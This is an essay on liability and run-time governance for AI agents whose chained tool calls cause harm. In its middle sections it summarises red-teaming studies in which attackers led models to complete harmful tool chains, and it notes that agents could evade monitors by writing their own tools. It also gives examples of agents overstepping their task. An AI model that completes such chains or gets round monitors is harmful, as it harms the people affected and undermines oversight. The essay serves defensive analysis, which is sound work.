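# Who answers when an AI agent's own choice of tools and goals leads to harm that no rule foresaw

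## AI agents, tool calls, chained goals and what accountability means

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model decides, step by step, what actions to take towards a goal that a person has given it. It can search the web, query a database, edit files or send an email, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Companies use agents to write software, deal with customers and draft internal reports. Because nobody writes out the sequence of actions beforehand, an agent can cause harm through a series of steps that its owner had individually permitted. Lawyers, regulators and engineers disagree about who should then answer for the harm, partly because they have different pictures of how agents work and mean different things by "answer for".

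### How an agent gets from a goal to an action

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The program around the model sends it a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for an outside program to do something, such as list the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool call, the surrounding program carries it out, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies with a message for the user and no further tool calls, which can take hundreds of tool calls for a single instruction.

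According to Anthropic's documentation page *How tool use works*, the model only emits a structured request, which either the customer's code or Anthropic's servers execute. Ordinary software therefore always sits between the model's request and the action, and some company controls that software. For most tools, it is the company that built the application. For a few, such as web search, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers, and several searches may take place before the customer's application receives anything. The model receives a description of each tool and the result of each call, but never the code inside the tool, so it has little means of finding out before a call that a description is misleading.

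The user need not supply any of the steps. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of a person who asks an agent to plan and book a holiday. The agent breaks this into smaller tasks (choose a place, search for accommodation, book travel, stay within the budget) and carries them out. If the only affordable flight lands a day early, finding a room for the extra night becomes a goal, though the user never mentioned it. In this process, called goal chaining, the agent sets intermediate goals for itself, each arising from the result of the last. Codex has a built-in tool for updating its plan, so its plan may change considerably during a job.

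An agent's early mistake can affect its later steps. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital regulator, describes a supply-chain agent that invents an inventory figure, causing later steps to order too much or too little stock. The framework also distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Its action-space is the range of things it can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Its autonomy is how freely it can decide among them, which depends on its instructions and how often a human has to approve its actions. Somebody chose both settings, so "the agent decided" is never a complete account of what happened.

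### An agent prepares a quarterly report

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with an agent asked to prepare a quarterly report. The agent reads customer records, queries financial data, fetches competitors' prices from the web and emails the result outside the company.

In an invented example, a sales manager at a wholesaler asks an AI agent for a sales report. The model requests the customer records because the report needs sales by customer. The records show that several large customers bought less than in the previous quarter, so the model sets out to explain the drop, a goal that no person gave it. It requests profit margins from the finance database and competitors' prices from the web, then drafts a section comparing what each large customer pays with what rivals charge. Because the last report went to a mailing list,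 the model requests an email sending the new one to the same list. One address on it belongs to an outside consultant who also works for a competitor, so the email reveals the customers' negotiated prices to someone who should never have had them.

The agent had permission to read the records and to send email. The harm came from doing one after the other, so a rule applied to each action separately tends to miss it.

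Kaptein and colleagues call the ordered record of such a run an execution path. They write it as P = (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ), where each step s has a type of action, an input and an output. A step may be a call to the language model, whose output can vary between runs even when the input is the same. It may instead be a call to a tool, which follows a defined format, or a handover to another agent, which then produces its own path. The paths they have seen range from a handful of steps to thousands. The output of an early step becomes part of the input to later ones, so whether the email was harmless depended on what the agent had read before sending it. The wholesaler could not have inspected this path in advance, because it did not exist until the run, and a second run of the same task might have produced a different one.

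### Who can see and change what

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, names three main parties: the model developer, the system deployer and the user. IMDA's later list adds the companies that supply platforms, finished agent systems and tools. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* reports another later list, from a recent statement of English law, that also includes the third parties whom the system affects. Five parties are enough to follow most of the argument.

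| Party | In the example | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: the company that built the model or the agent (EU law calls it the provider) | The AI company that supplied the wholesaler | Its own training and test results; whatever records of use it keeps | The model's general behaviour, built-in safeguards, warnings to customers |
| Deployer: the organisation that puts the agent to work and gives it access to systems | The wholesaler | Its databases, permissions and mailing lists; a log of tool calls, if the product keeps one | Which tools and data the agent can reach, and which actions need approval |
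| User: the person who gives the agent a task | The sales manager | The request, the finished report and any steps shown on screen | The wording of the task, and whether to delegate it at all |
| Tool provider: the company whose service the agent calls | The email company | The request that reaches its own service | Limits and checks on that service |
| Injured third party | The customers whose prices leaked | Usually nothing until the harm is done | Nothing |

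Nobody in the table both sees the whole run as it happens and can change every part of it. The developer does not know that the wholesaler's mailing list is out of date, and it may not have a record of the run afterwards. Bolin explains that OpenAI's customers can choose "zero data retention", under which the company does not store their data. The wholesaler knows its own business but cannot retrain the model. IMDA warns that agents from outside suppliers can be hard to observe and control, and advises buyers to ask for logs of tool calls and, if there are none, to consider keeping sensitive data away from the agent.

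The sales manager may not know what standing instructions the agent is working under. The programmer Simon Willison notes that coding agents usually start with a system prompt, which can run to hundreds of lines and which the user does not see. The email company sees much the same message and attached report whatever the agent read beforehand. One company's safeguards also may not cover another company's tools. In Codex, the sandbox (a restricted environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach) covers only the product's own command-line tool, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own protections.

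One company can hold several of these roles. If the wholesaler built its own agent on another company's model, it is the deployer and, in part, the developer. The term "deployer" also varies between sources. Shavit and colleagues use it for the company that builds an application around the model, whereas IMDA calls that company a system provider and treats the deployer as a separate role, so two people who agree that "the deployer should answer" may have different companies in mind.

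### Four questions inside the word "responsible"

Asking who was responsible for a leak can mean asking what caused it, who must explain it, who deserves the blame or who must pay. The answer may be a different party in each case.

To decide what caused a harm, courts usually begin with the "but for" test, which is whether the harm would have happened without the conduct. Too many things in the example pass this test, because the leak might not have happened without the manager's request, the permission to send email, the old mailing list or the way the developer trained the model. According to the Law Commission, the harm must also have been a reasonably foreseeable consequence of the conduct, and no unconnected event must have broken the chain between them. A defendant could try to argue that the agent's own unpredicted choice was such an event.

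Explaining what the agent did, on whose authority and under what checks, is a separate duty. IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the humans who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. The duty to explain can fall on a party that did nothing wrong. The wholesaler owes its customers an explanation of the leak even if the fault turns out to lie in the model, and without a usable log it may be unable to give one.

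Blame is for people who could and should have acted otherwise. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user, living outside Japan, who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval before purchases, and the user could have withheld the agent's ability to buy things. Even the airline could have required a human's consent. Because all four had a chance to prevent the loss, each can blame the others. The opposite case, in which nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm, is called a responsibility gap.

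The reasons for making someone pay are partly different from the reasons for blaming them. A key goal for Shavit and colleagues is to give somebody an incentive to make harm rarer and less severe, so they want at least one person or company to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. On that reasoning, a company may owe money even if nobody thinks badly of it. Someone can also be at fault without paying, as when an employee is careless and the employer pays. The Law Commission points out that plenty of harm between humans leads to no liability either, so a "liability gap" needs filling only if the purposes of liability law call for it. This seems right, and it means that an argument for new law has to show both that a gap exists and that those purposes call for filling it.

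### Negligence, strict liability and attribution

An AI agent is not a legal person, so no one can sue or prosecute it. Three legal ideas cover most of the ways to hold someone else responsible. The outlines below follow English law; other systems differ in the details.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. According to Whittaker's summary of a July 2026 legal statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, the defendant must owe the injured person a duty of care and fall short of the required standard, and that failure must cause foreseeable harm. The wholesaler's customers might argue that a reasonable company would have required approval before the agent sent anything outside the company. A company that took every reasonable precaution is not negligent, even if the harm is severe.

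Defective products usually fall under strict liability. The claimant has to prove the defect and the harm it caused, and the producer cannot defend itself by showing that its engineers were careful. The Law Commission explains that one purpose of this rule is to place responsibility on those in the supply chain who are best able to reduce the harm and insure against it. Countries differ on whether the rule covers a software-only agent.

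Attribution is the rule by which a court treats a system's action as the action of a particular person or company. Hausfeld's *Old Law, New Tech*, a law firm article, mentions a court that attributed a chatbot's replies to the company and rejected the idea that they came from an independent third party. By the same reasoning, the agent's email would be the wholesaler's email, but the customers would still have to show that sending it was a legal wrong. Attribution differs from vicarious liability, under which an employer answers for wrongs that an employee commits. Whittaker's summary implies that an AI system cannot commit a legal wrong of its own, so there is no wrong for an employer to answer for. If an employee uses the agent wrongfully, ordinary vicarious liability applies.

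### Four views of who should answer

The first view holds the deployer responsible because it chose to use an agent, gave it access to data and email, and stood to gain from the work. A speaker quoted in the Law Gazette came close to this view, saying that in most real examples the cause of harm is somebody's use of AI or decision not to use it. The second view holds the developer responsible, because only the developer can change how the model chooses its next step, and because a flaw in one model can recur at every company that uses it. The third divides responsibility according to control, so that each party answers for what it could see and change. The fourth is that existing law leaves a gap. The same speaker acknowledged a question about harm that follows a reasonable decision to deploy, and people who think such cases will be common want a new scheme for them. Shavit and colleagues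 mention one of the more radical proposals, legal personhood for agents with compulsory insurance.

Much of the disagreement is about three questions that evidence can help settle. The first is whether the harm was foreseeable. If a reasonable wholesaler would have expected an agent to gather confidential data and send it to the wrong place, negligence law can deal with the case and a new scheme is harder to justify. The second is whether an available control would have stopped the email, and who could have installed it. If the missing control was an approval step, that suggests the deployer is responsible, while a fault that only retraining could fix suggests the developer is. The third is whether anyone can reconstruct the chain of decisions afterwards. Dividing responsibility by control requires proof of who controlled what. Where the records are missing, there is a much stronger case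 for making one party liable for the whole loss or paying the victims from a common fund.

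## Why rules fixed in advance miss harmful chains of permitted steps

In the sales-report example, the wholesaler's agent leaked the negotiated prices without breaking any of the wholesaler's rules. The wholesaler has a good defence if no rule written beforehand could have stopped the leak, but a poor one if an ordinary rule would have.

### One answer per tool

The simplest rule is a list of allowed tools. Before each tool call, a program checks whether the tool is on the agent's list. Kaptein and colleagues write this check as a function of only the agent and the type of action. It returns 0 (no violation) if the type of action belongs to the set Allowed(A) for agent A, and 1 otherwise.

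Suppose that on Monday, before reading anything, the agent emails the outside mailing list to say that the report will come out on Friday. On Friday it reads the customer records and emails the report to the same list. Both times, the check receives only the agent's identity and "send email", so it must return the same answer. The wholesaler therefore cannot allow Monday's email and forbid Friday's. A rule like this, which allows or forbids an action regardless of what the agent has done so far, is a static policy, while a rule whose result depends on the earlier steps is a path-dependent policy.

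Static policies can be more specific than a list of tools. The wholesaler could have limited email to internal addresses or scanned messages for certain kinds of content. These rules help when the danger is visible in the action itself. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a content filter can find a social security number in an email but cannot tell that the agent read confidential deal data before writing the email.

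Permitted steps can also cause harm in combination when nothing leaves the company. A Microsoft paper, *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026), describes a database tool that handles confidential data and a planning tool with weaker access controls. If an agent uses them together, the planning tool may process confidential data without the protection the company requires. Checking every pair of tools can still miss a conflict among three. If one tool may run only in network zones A and B, another only in B and C, and a third only in A and C, each pair shares a zone, but no zone is open to all three.

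Stewart, in *Ethical Non-Closure Under Agentification* (2026), gives an example from hiring. A company screens CVs, tests skills and then interviews candidates. Its rule is that a protected group's pass rate must be at least 80% of the majority's, and each stage just meets it. Over the whole process the ratio is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, which is far below the standard. The arithmetic would be the same if humans ran every stage, so this kind of failure is not specific to AI. A rule about the overall ratio, which the company could set in advance, would catch it. Stewart accepts that checking single actions may be enough for simpler systems, such as a spam filter that classifies each email separately and stores nothing about earlier ones.

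### Five properties that make agents harder to check

Ordinary software combines permitted steps too, but its owner can read the code and test the sequence before using it. Kaptein and colleagues name five properties of agents that make such checks difficult.

**Non-determinism.** An agent may take different paths on the same task, so there is no single behaviour to test. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) offer a rough measure of this in *ChainFuzzer*. For each of 200 chains of tools, they generated a request meant to lead an agent through the chain and ran it ten times. The agent followed the intended chain in only 27% of runs, although some misses came from missing files or wrong parameters. After software revised the requests, the figure rose to 95%. An agent's path can therefore be fairly predictable if somebody specifies the task closely enough, but much of the reason for using an agent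 is to avoid having to specify the task so closely.

An agent's model chooses its tools as it runs, so a reviewer has no fixed sequence of steps to read. With a conventional reporting program, the reviewer could read the code and confirm that customer records never reach the email function.

**Path length varies.** One run may take six steps and the next sixty, so a company cannot approve the work as a fixed list of stages. This seems the least troublesome of the five properties, because the company can cap the number of steps.

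An agent that can write and run code can modify itself by adding new abilities. It might write a function that sends email directly, bypassing the email tool that the company monitors. The list of tools then no longer covers everything the agent can do. In March 2026, Kaptein and colleagues called self-modification an emerging concern, because most agents inside companies could not run code without restrictions.

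A bank may separate an advisory agent from a trading agent with an information barrier. If the advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then asks the trading agent for help, the reply may combine information that the bank has to keep apart. Each agent has stayed within its own permissions, so checking either one alone reveals nothing wrong.

Chained goals make this harder by bringing in actions that nobody listed for the task. The wholesaler's agent looked up profit margins in a finance database that was on its list, presumably for some other purpose, but the list did not record purposes. Wu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to find a patch for a software bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step is sensible for the task, but together they let a stranger's code run on the user's computer. Stewart calls it "harm laundering"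 when every intermediate goal complies with the rules and responsibility disappears as the task splits into parts.

### How many sequences are there?

The Microsoft paper by Schneider and colleagues uses a catalogue of 32 tools, 22 of which mirror those of a working coding agent. Even with a catalogue this small, the number of possible tool combinations grows quickly.

| What to count | Working | Number |
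|---|---|---|
| Pairs of different tools | 32 × 31 ÷ 2 | 496 |
| Sets of three different tools | 32 × 31 × 30 ÷ 6 | 4,960 |
| Ordered sequences of five calls, repeats allowed | 32⁵ | 33,554,432 |
| Five-call sequences that include the email tool | 32⁵ − 31⁵ | 4,925,281 |
| Five-call sequences with an email at some point after a read of customer records | 32⁵ − 36 × 31⁴ | 307,676 |

A sixth call takes the number of ordered sequences past one billion. Every email counts as the same action in these figures, regardless of its recipient or content.

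One rule can cover a whole class of sequences, so nobody has to review all 33.6 million one at a time, which would be infeasible. The rule "No email after reading customer records" forbids 307,676 of the sequences in the table and allows the rest. Subtracting the number of allowed sequences from the total gives this figure. In an allowed sequence, the agent either never reads the records, which leaves 31 choices for each of the five calls (31⁵), or first reads them at one of five positions, which leaves 31 choices for each of the other four calls (5 × 31⁴). The number of allowed sequences is therefore 36 × 31⁴.

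A complete ban on email is just as short a rule, but it forbids 16 times as many sequences, including every harmless message, and would make the wholesaler's agent much less useful. Companies can also reduce the number of combinations by grouping similar tools. The 32 tools in the catalogue fall under 16 security policies, so there are 120 pairs of policies to consider instead of 496 pairs of tools. The large number of possible sequences therefore doesn't mean that rules must fail. The harder task is knowing which classes of sequence are harmful.

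### What tests on real agents found

Wu and colleagues tested 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools in total. They looked for routes by which text from an untrusted source could reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command or querying a database. They counted a flaw only after triggering it and observing the effect. They confirmed 365 flaws in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of these (83%) needed more than one tool. Without the part that traces data from one tool to the next, their software found only 63. About three-fifths of the flaws depended on a malicious user, and the rest on outside material such as web pages.

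A tester who examined each tool separately would have missed most of these flaws, but stopping them does not always require a path-dependent policy. Some of the remedies that Wu and colleagues recommend are static rules for the last tool in the chain, such as accepting only fixed command templates or contacting only approved websites. These rules block the dangerous step however the agent reached it. The results do not show how often such flaws cause harm in everyday use, because the testers were trying to trigger them and adapted their inputs to get past the model's refusals.

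In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would complete a harmful sequence of tool calls. Each of the 483 cases was a chain of two to six calls in which every call but the last looks harmless. In one case, an agent compresses an important document, deletes the original as a duplicate, and later deletes all compressed files to free up space, which destroys the only copy. The model under test received a history in which the earlier steps had already happened, and a simulated attacker then had three turns to get it to take the final step. The attacker succeeded in 91.2% of cases on average across eight models, which seldom refused.

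The chain explains only part of that success. In a comparison on 390 of the cases, the attacker succeeded 95.1% of the time with the earlier steps and 72.8% of the time without them, so the models often took the harmful step anyway. Li and colleagues also ran 32 tasks on real tools, where the attacker had to discover what files and data existed. Success fell to 35.5%, which was still nearly three times the rate without a prepared chain. These were deliberate attacks on models from 2024 and 2025, and they don't measure how often an agent will carry out a harmful sequence by accident.

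One defence in the study was a written instruction to weigh the harms and benefits of each tool call in light of the whole conversation. With GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, it cut the attacker's success rate on the first turn from 87% to 59%. By the third turn, the rate was back to 87%, compared with 93% with no defence. The instruction was fixed in advance and required the model to consider earlier turns, but nothing forced the model to follow it.

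### A fixed rule can depend on history

Financial firms used path-dependent policies long before AI agents existed. Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), put one into mathematical form. The policy governs market analysts, who must not advise a company if they have inside knowledge of a competitor. Suppose a firm holds files on a bank and two rival oil companies. A new analyst may open any of them. After opening one oil company's file, the analyst may still open the bank's but not the other oil company's.

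To apply the rule, a computer keeps a table with a row for each analyst and a column for each file, and records which files each analyst has opened. It grants a request if the analyst has already opened a file on the same company, or has opened nothing on any of that company's competitors. The rule never changes, but whether it allows a given request depends on what the analyst has opened before. Brewer and Nash note that the London Stock Exchange's requirements of this kind had the authority of law, so even a rule fixed in advance can take past actions into account.

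The wholesaler's version could bar the agent from emailing anyone outside the company once it has read negotiated prices. To apply this rule, a program has to store only whether the agent has read the prices. Kaptein and colleagues, who propose a general framework for such rules, expect that most of the rules companies need would require only a few stored facts.

Brewer and Nash also found two problems that arise with agents. First, information can cross the wall through an intermediary. An analyst with access to Oil Company A and the bank might copy A's secrets into the bank's file, where a colleague who works on Oil Company B can read them. Brewer and Nash therefore restricted where an analyst may write. Second, an analyst could open both oil companies' files by using two programs, so they insisted that the table track people rather than programs. By the same logic, a company should probably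 treat an agent and any helper agents it starts as one.

### The limits of checking permissions beforehand

A company cannot always prove, by examining its permissions before an agent starts, that no dangerous access will ever result. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved this limit in *Protection in Operating Systems*. Their model has a table of who has which rights over which files, and a set of commands that change the table and can run in any order. One command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. They asked whether the commands could ever add a particular right to a place in the table where it was absent.

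Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question correctly for every system. The commands are simple, but they can make the table simulate any computer program, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected two errors in the original paper and showed that several other versions of the question are also undecidable.

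The theorem rules out a method that works for all systems, but people can still prove things about particular systems. In an example from Tripunitara and Li, Alice owns a file, and the only command that grants the right to read can be run only by someone who already has that right. Nobody has it at the start, so no sequence of commands can give it to anyone.

The theorem is also about how rights spread, but the wholesaler's agent could read the records and send email from the beginning, and it never gained another right. If an agent's tools and permissions cannot change, the company can check the list to see what the agent is allowed to do. The theorem matters more for agents that can create accounts, grant access or write their own tools. Even for those agents, it seems only to strengthen the case for withholding those powers, and it does not show that every rule will fail.

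### What a run-time monitor can enforce

A monitor that checks each action just before it happens does not need to predict every possible run. Checking actions in this way while the agent works is called run-time enforcement. Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a program's steps and stop the program. Such a rule has to meet three conditions:

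- The monitor can judge each run on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right.
- Any violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call rules of this kind safety properties, a narrower idea than safety in the everyday sense. One of Schneider's examples, which forbids a program from sending a message after it has read a file, is close to the rule that the wholesaler needed. The monitor has two states, "no file read" and "file read". It allows everything until the program reads a file, and then everything except sending. Basin et al. (2012) note that history-based access rules in general belong to the class that Schneider identified.

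A monitor that watches only one run cannot enforce the rule "The email must not reveal the negotiated prices." Whether an email reveals the prices depends partly on whether its text would have been different if the prices had been different, and the monitor cannot observe those other runs. It has to enforce a stricter rule, such as no outside email after reading the prices, which prevents the leak but also blocks a harmless note saying that the report will be late. The monitor also cannot enforce rules that require something to happen eventually. For example, it cannot make a seller deliver after taking payment, although it can stop the seller from doing anything else.

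Even an enforceable rule can fail if its terms are defined too narrowly. Schneider warns that "no sending" works only if whoever writes the rule has identified every way of sending a message, including obscure ones. With an agent, those might include the wording of a web search, since an outside company receives it. The program must also be unable to tamper with the monitor, which is hard to guarantee if an agent can write and run its own code. Some actions, such as web searches run on the developer's servers, may also happen where the deployer's monitor cannot stop them.

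### Three faults behind "our rules did not cover it"

When a company says its rules did not cover a harm, it may be describing any of three faults, and each bears differently on who should answer for the harm.

The rule may not have taken the agent's earlier steps into account. The wholesaler allowed reading and emailing separately and had no check that connected them. Engineers have known in principle how to fix this since at least 1989, so a company that had the means to do so will struggle to call the leak unavoidable. But the wholesaler may not have had the means. If the agent product offers no way to check a tool call against earlier ones, the complaint shifts towards whoever designed the product.

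A rule may be missing because nobody thought to write it. Suppose the wholesaler's monitor had kept a record of everything, but the company had approved the whole mailing list to receive confidential reports. The email would still have gone to the consultant who works for a competitor. Chained goals make such omissions more likely, because the agent may reach data that nobody associated with the task. Whether the omission was careless depends on what a reasonable company would have expected. A broad default can cover some of the cases nobody foresaw. For example, "Ask before sending anything outside the company" would have given someone a chance to stop the email, even if nobody had foreseen the problem with the consultant.

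It may also be impossible to state the rule precisely. An experienced employee understands "do not share sensitive information with people who should not have it", but no list of files and addresses fully captures what it means. The company must adopt a stricter rule that blocks some useful work, rely on the judgement of a person or another model, or accept the risk. Even if an agent chose the steps that led to the harm, people at the company chose among these options, and others can ask them to justify their decision.

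## The case that whoever puts the agent to work answers for it

The wholesaler made the decisions that let the agent send customers' prices to a competitor's consultant, though it never decided to send them. It could also have switched the agent off at any time. The customers made none of these decisions and shared none of the savings. On this view, the wholesaler should answer to them for the leak, even if the way the agent caused it surprised everyone.

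A company that pays for a system that chooses its own steps has accepted that some of those choices will be unexpected, so surprise is a weak excuse. In *AI and Liability*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that if a company had to pay for the mistakes of human writers, lawyers or doctors but not for those of an AI, it would have a reason to replace the humans even where the AI did the job worse.

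Suppose the agent saves the wholesaler £20,000 a year, but each year there is a 1 in 50 chance of a leak that costs the wholesaler's customers £1.5 million. The expected harm is £30,000 a year, so using the agent does more harm than good. The wholesaler will use it anyway if the customers bear the loss, but if the wholesaler bears the loss, it will look for something better, such as an approval step that costs £5,000 a year and cuts the chance of a leak to 1 in 500. The expected harm then falls to £3,000 a year, and the agent brings a net benefit of £12,000 a year.

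### Articles 7 and 8 of the UN model law

Companies have let computers place orders for decades, so contract lawyers have had time to work out who must honour them. In July 2024 the UN's commission on trade law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it published with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law has no force in a country until that country enacts it, and it covers only the use of automated systems, including non-deterministic ones, to form or perform contracts.

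Article 7 settles whose action it was. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding this, perhaps in the rules of a trading platform, that procedure applies. Otherwise the action belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose. According to the guide, a court should look for the person with the strongest link to the action, considering factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. That person need not have known about the system's individual steps. Nobody can avoid attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.

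Article 7 leaves liability to other law and does not affect any claim the user has against the company that designed or ran the system. A deployer may therefore have to pay the other party first and recover some of the money from its supplier later.

Article 8 is an optional provision, which countries can leave out. It starts from the principle that whoever uses an automated system in trade bears the risk of what it produces, and then makes an exception. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other party may not rely on an action if two conditions both hold:

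- The party that used the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that the first party did not expect it.

Suppose the wholesaler has bought 100 rolls of packing tape a month from the same supplier for three years. It tells its agent to restock, and the agent orders 10,000. Under article 7, the order is the wholesaler's. Whether the supplier can insist on it depends on the circumstances at the time.

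| Circumstances | Could the wholesaler reasonably have expected the order? | Should the supplier have known it was unexpected? | May the supplier rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regular supplier receives the order, and the agent has never made such a mistake before | Probably not | Yes, after three years of orders for 100 | No |
| A new supplier receives it, and its customers often buy 10,000 rolls | Probably not | No | Yes |
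| The regular supplier receives it, but the agent made the same mistake last week and the wholesaler left it running | Yes | Makes no difference | Yes |

In the first case the supplier cannot make the wholesaler pay for 10,000 rolls. Article 8 does not change the order to 100 rolls, so ordinary contract law would decide whether any contract remains. The result would be different if the sales manager had typed 10,000 by mistake, because article 8 does not cover a human's typing errors.

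The exception works best when the other party is clearly taking advantage. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes a customer who talked a car dealer's chatbot into "selling" a new car for one dollar. That customer could hardly claim to believe the dealer expected the sale.

It works less well when unexpected behaviour is common. Gilbert + Tobin note that with AI "the unexpected is to be expected". They cite a study in which shopping agents paid substantially more than the user's maximum budget about 10% of the time, rising towards 20% when the budget was in the middle of the range. A company that knew of such figures would struggle to show that it could not reasonably have expected an overpriced order. As evidence of agents' mistakes builds up, the first condition becomes harder to meet and more of the risk stays with the deployer.

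The Model Law does not cover the leaked prices, because the email was not a step in forming or performing a contract. The guide suggests that the law's ideas may still help with other kinds of legal duty. By analogy with article 7, the email would be treated as the wholesaler's. An analogy with article 8 would not protect the wholesaler, because the exception applies only against someone who knew or should have known that something was wrong, and the customers had no chance to notice that.

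### What California's AB 316 rules out

California has dealt with harm outside contracts more directly. The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which began as a bill called AB 316 and took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that allegedly caused the harm. Such a defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the wholesaler's customers sued in California, its possible arguments would probably fare as follows:

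- "The agent decided by itself to send the email." The section bars this defence.
- "The consultant already had the prices from someone else." This is about causation, and the wholesaler may still argue it.
- "No reasonable company would have expected an agent to do this." The wholesaler may also present evidence on foreseeability.
- "The developer's faulty safeguard was partly to blame." This survives too, because the section allows evidence of comparative fault, meaning the share of blame that belongs to someone else.

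The last two arguments are clearly protected only because of a late change to the bill. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence defendants could still use.

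TechNet had also objected that the bill would create strict liability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version, rejects this objection on the grounds that the bill removes one theoretical defence without changing the basis of liability. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) adds that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case, and that no defendant is known to have won with the defence the bill abolishes.

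AB 316 gives the deployer view less support than it first appears to, because it treats developers and deployers alike and does not say which of them should pay. The Assembly committee's analysis quoted a description of the bill as a way to stop defendants from arguing that an AI acted unforeseeably, but the final text lets them present evidence on foreseeability. A wholesaler that cannot argue that the agent acted on its own may still be able to argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. Courts will have to distinguish these similar arguments, and the difference is that the second depends on what the wholesaler knew and should have expected.

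### The comparison with an employer

If a sales assistant had carelessly emailed the negotiated prices, the wholesaler would have been vicariously liable, and the customers would not have needed to prove that any manager was careless. It seems odd that the customers should be worse off because the wholesaler gave the same work to software.

Since an AI agent cannot commit a legal wrong, the employer rule does not apply directly. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes a way to get a similar result. Many legal rules depend on what somebody intended or knew, and AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so a company might escape those rules by having a program do the work.

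Ayres and Balkin answer that the law already has two methods for cases where intentions are missing or hard to prove. It can treat a party as having intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it can compare the party's conduct with that of a reasonable person, whatever the party was thinking. They would use both for AI. The usual reason for examining a defendant's actual state of mind is to protect human freedom. For example, a speaker who fears being sued over an honest mistake may say nothing. An AI program has no such freedom to protect, so there is little harm in judging its behaviour without examining its state of mind.

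Ayres and Balkin argue that companies should not get a lower duty of care by replacing a person with an AI. A firm that uses an agent to manage clients' money would owe them the same high standard of care as a human adviser. People can also be responsible for the choice to use AI at all. Ayres and Balkin would also hold designers liable for careless design, much as the law does for makers of defective products.

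Under their proposal, the objective standard might be negligence or strict liability, depending on the area of law, and which one applies could decide the wholesaler's case. Suppose the wholesaler had tested its agent for months and required approval for every new email address, and the leak still happened. Under negligence, the customers would probably lose, because the wholesaler took reasonable care. Under a full version of the employer rule, they would probably win, because they would need to show only that the agent's conduct fell below that of a careful employee. The claim that surprise is no excuse therefore holds completely only under the employer rule, since a company sued for negligence can still defend itself by showing that no reasonable company would have foreseen the harm.

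Employers can also argue that the employee was acting outside the job. The Assembly committee asks whether owners of "rogue AI" will try the same defence. It would fail in the sales-report case, since emailing the report was part of the task. It would be more plausible if the agent had broken into a competitor's computers to find its prices. Even then, there is reason to allow the defence less often for agents than for employees, because a victim can sue an employee who goes beyond the job but can't sue an agent.

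Some scholars would solve that problem by making agents legal persons. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that this is unnecessary, because courts can attribute an AI's conduct to people, and for particular purposes even treat the conduct as intentional, without giving the AI any legal status.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow the discount after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars in total and applied for the discount, but the airline refused.

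In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The member found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Moffatt won $812.02, including interest and fees.

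Moffatt won against Air Canada on negligent misrepresentation, which required a finding that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. That is narrower than the rule the decision is often treated as proving, that companies answer for whatever their AI does. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was, and a company that could show careful testing and monitoring might do better. A small-claims tribunal also does not bind other courts, and this chatbot only gave information, whereas an agent can send emails and spend money. The tribunal's rejection of the argument that the chatbot was a "separate entity" should still carry over to agents, because it did not depend on how the chatbot worked.

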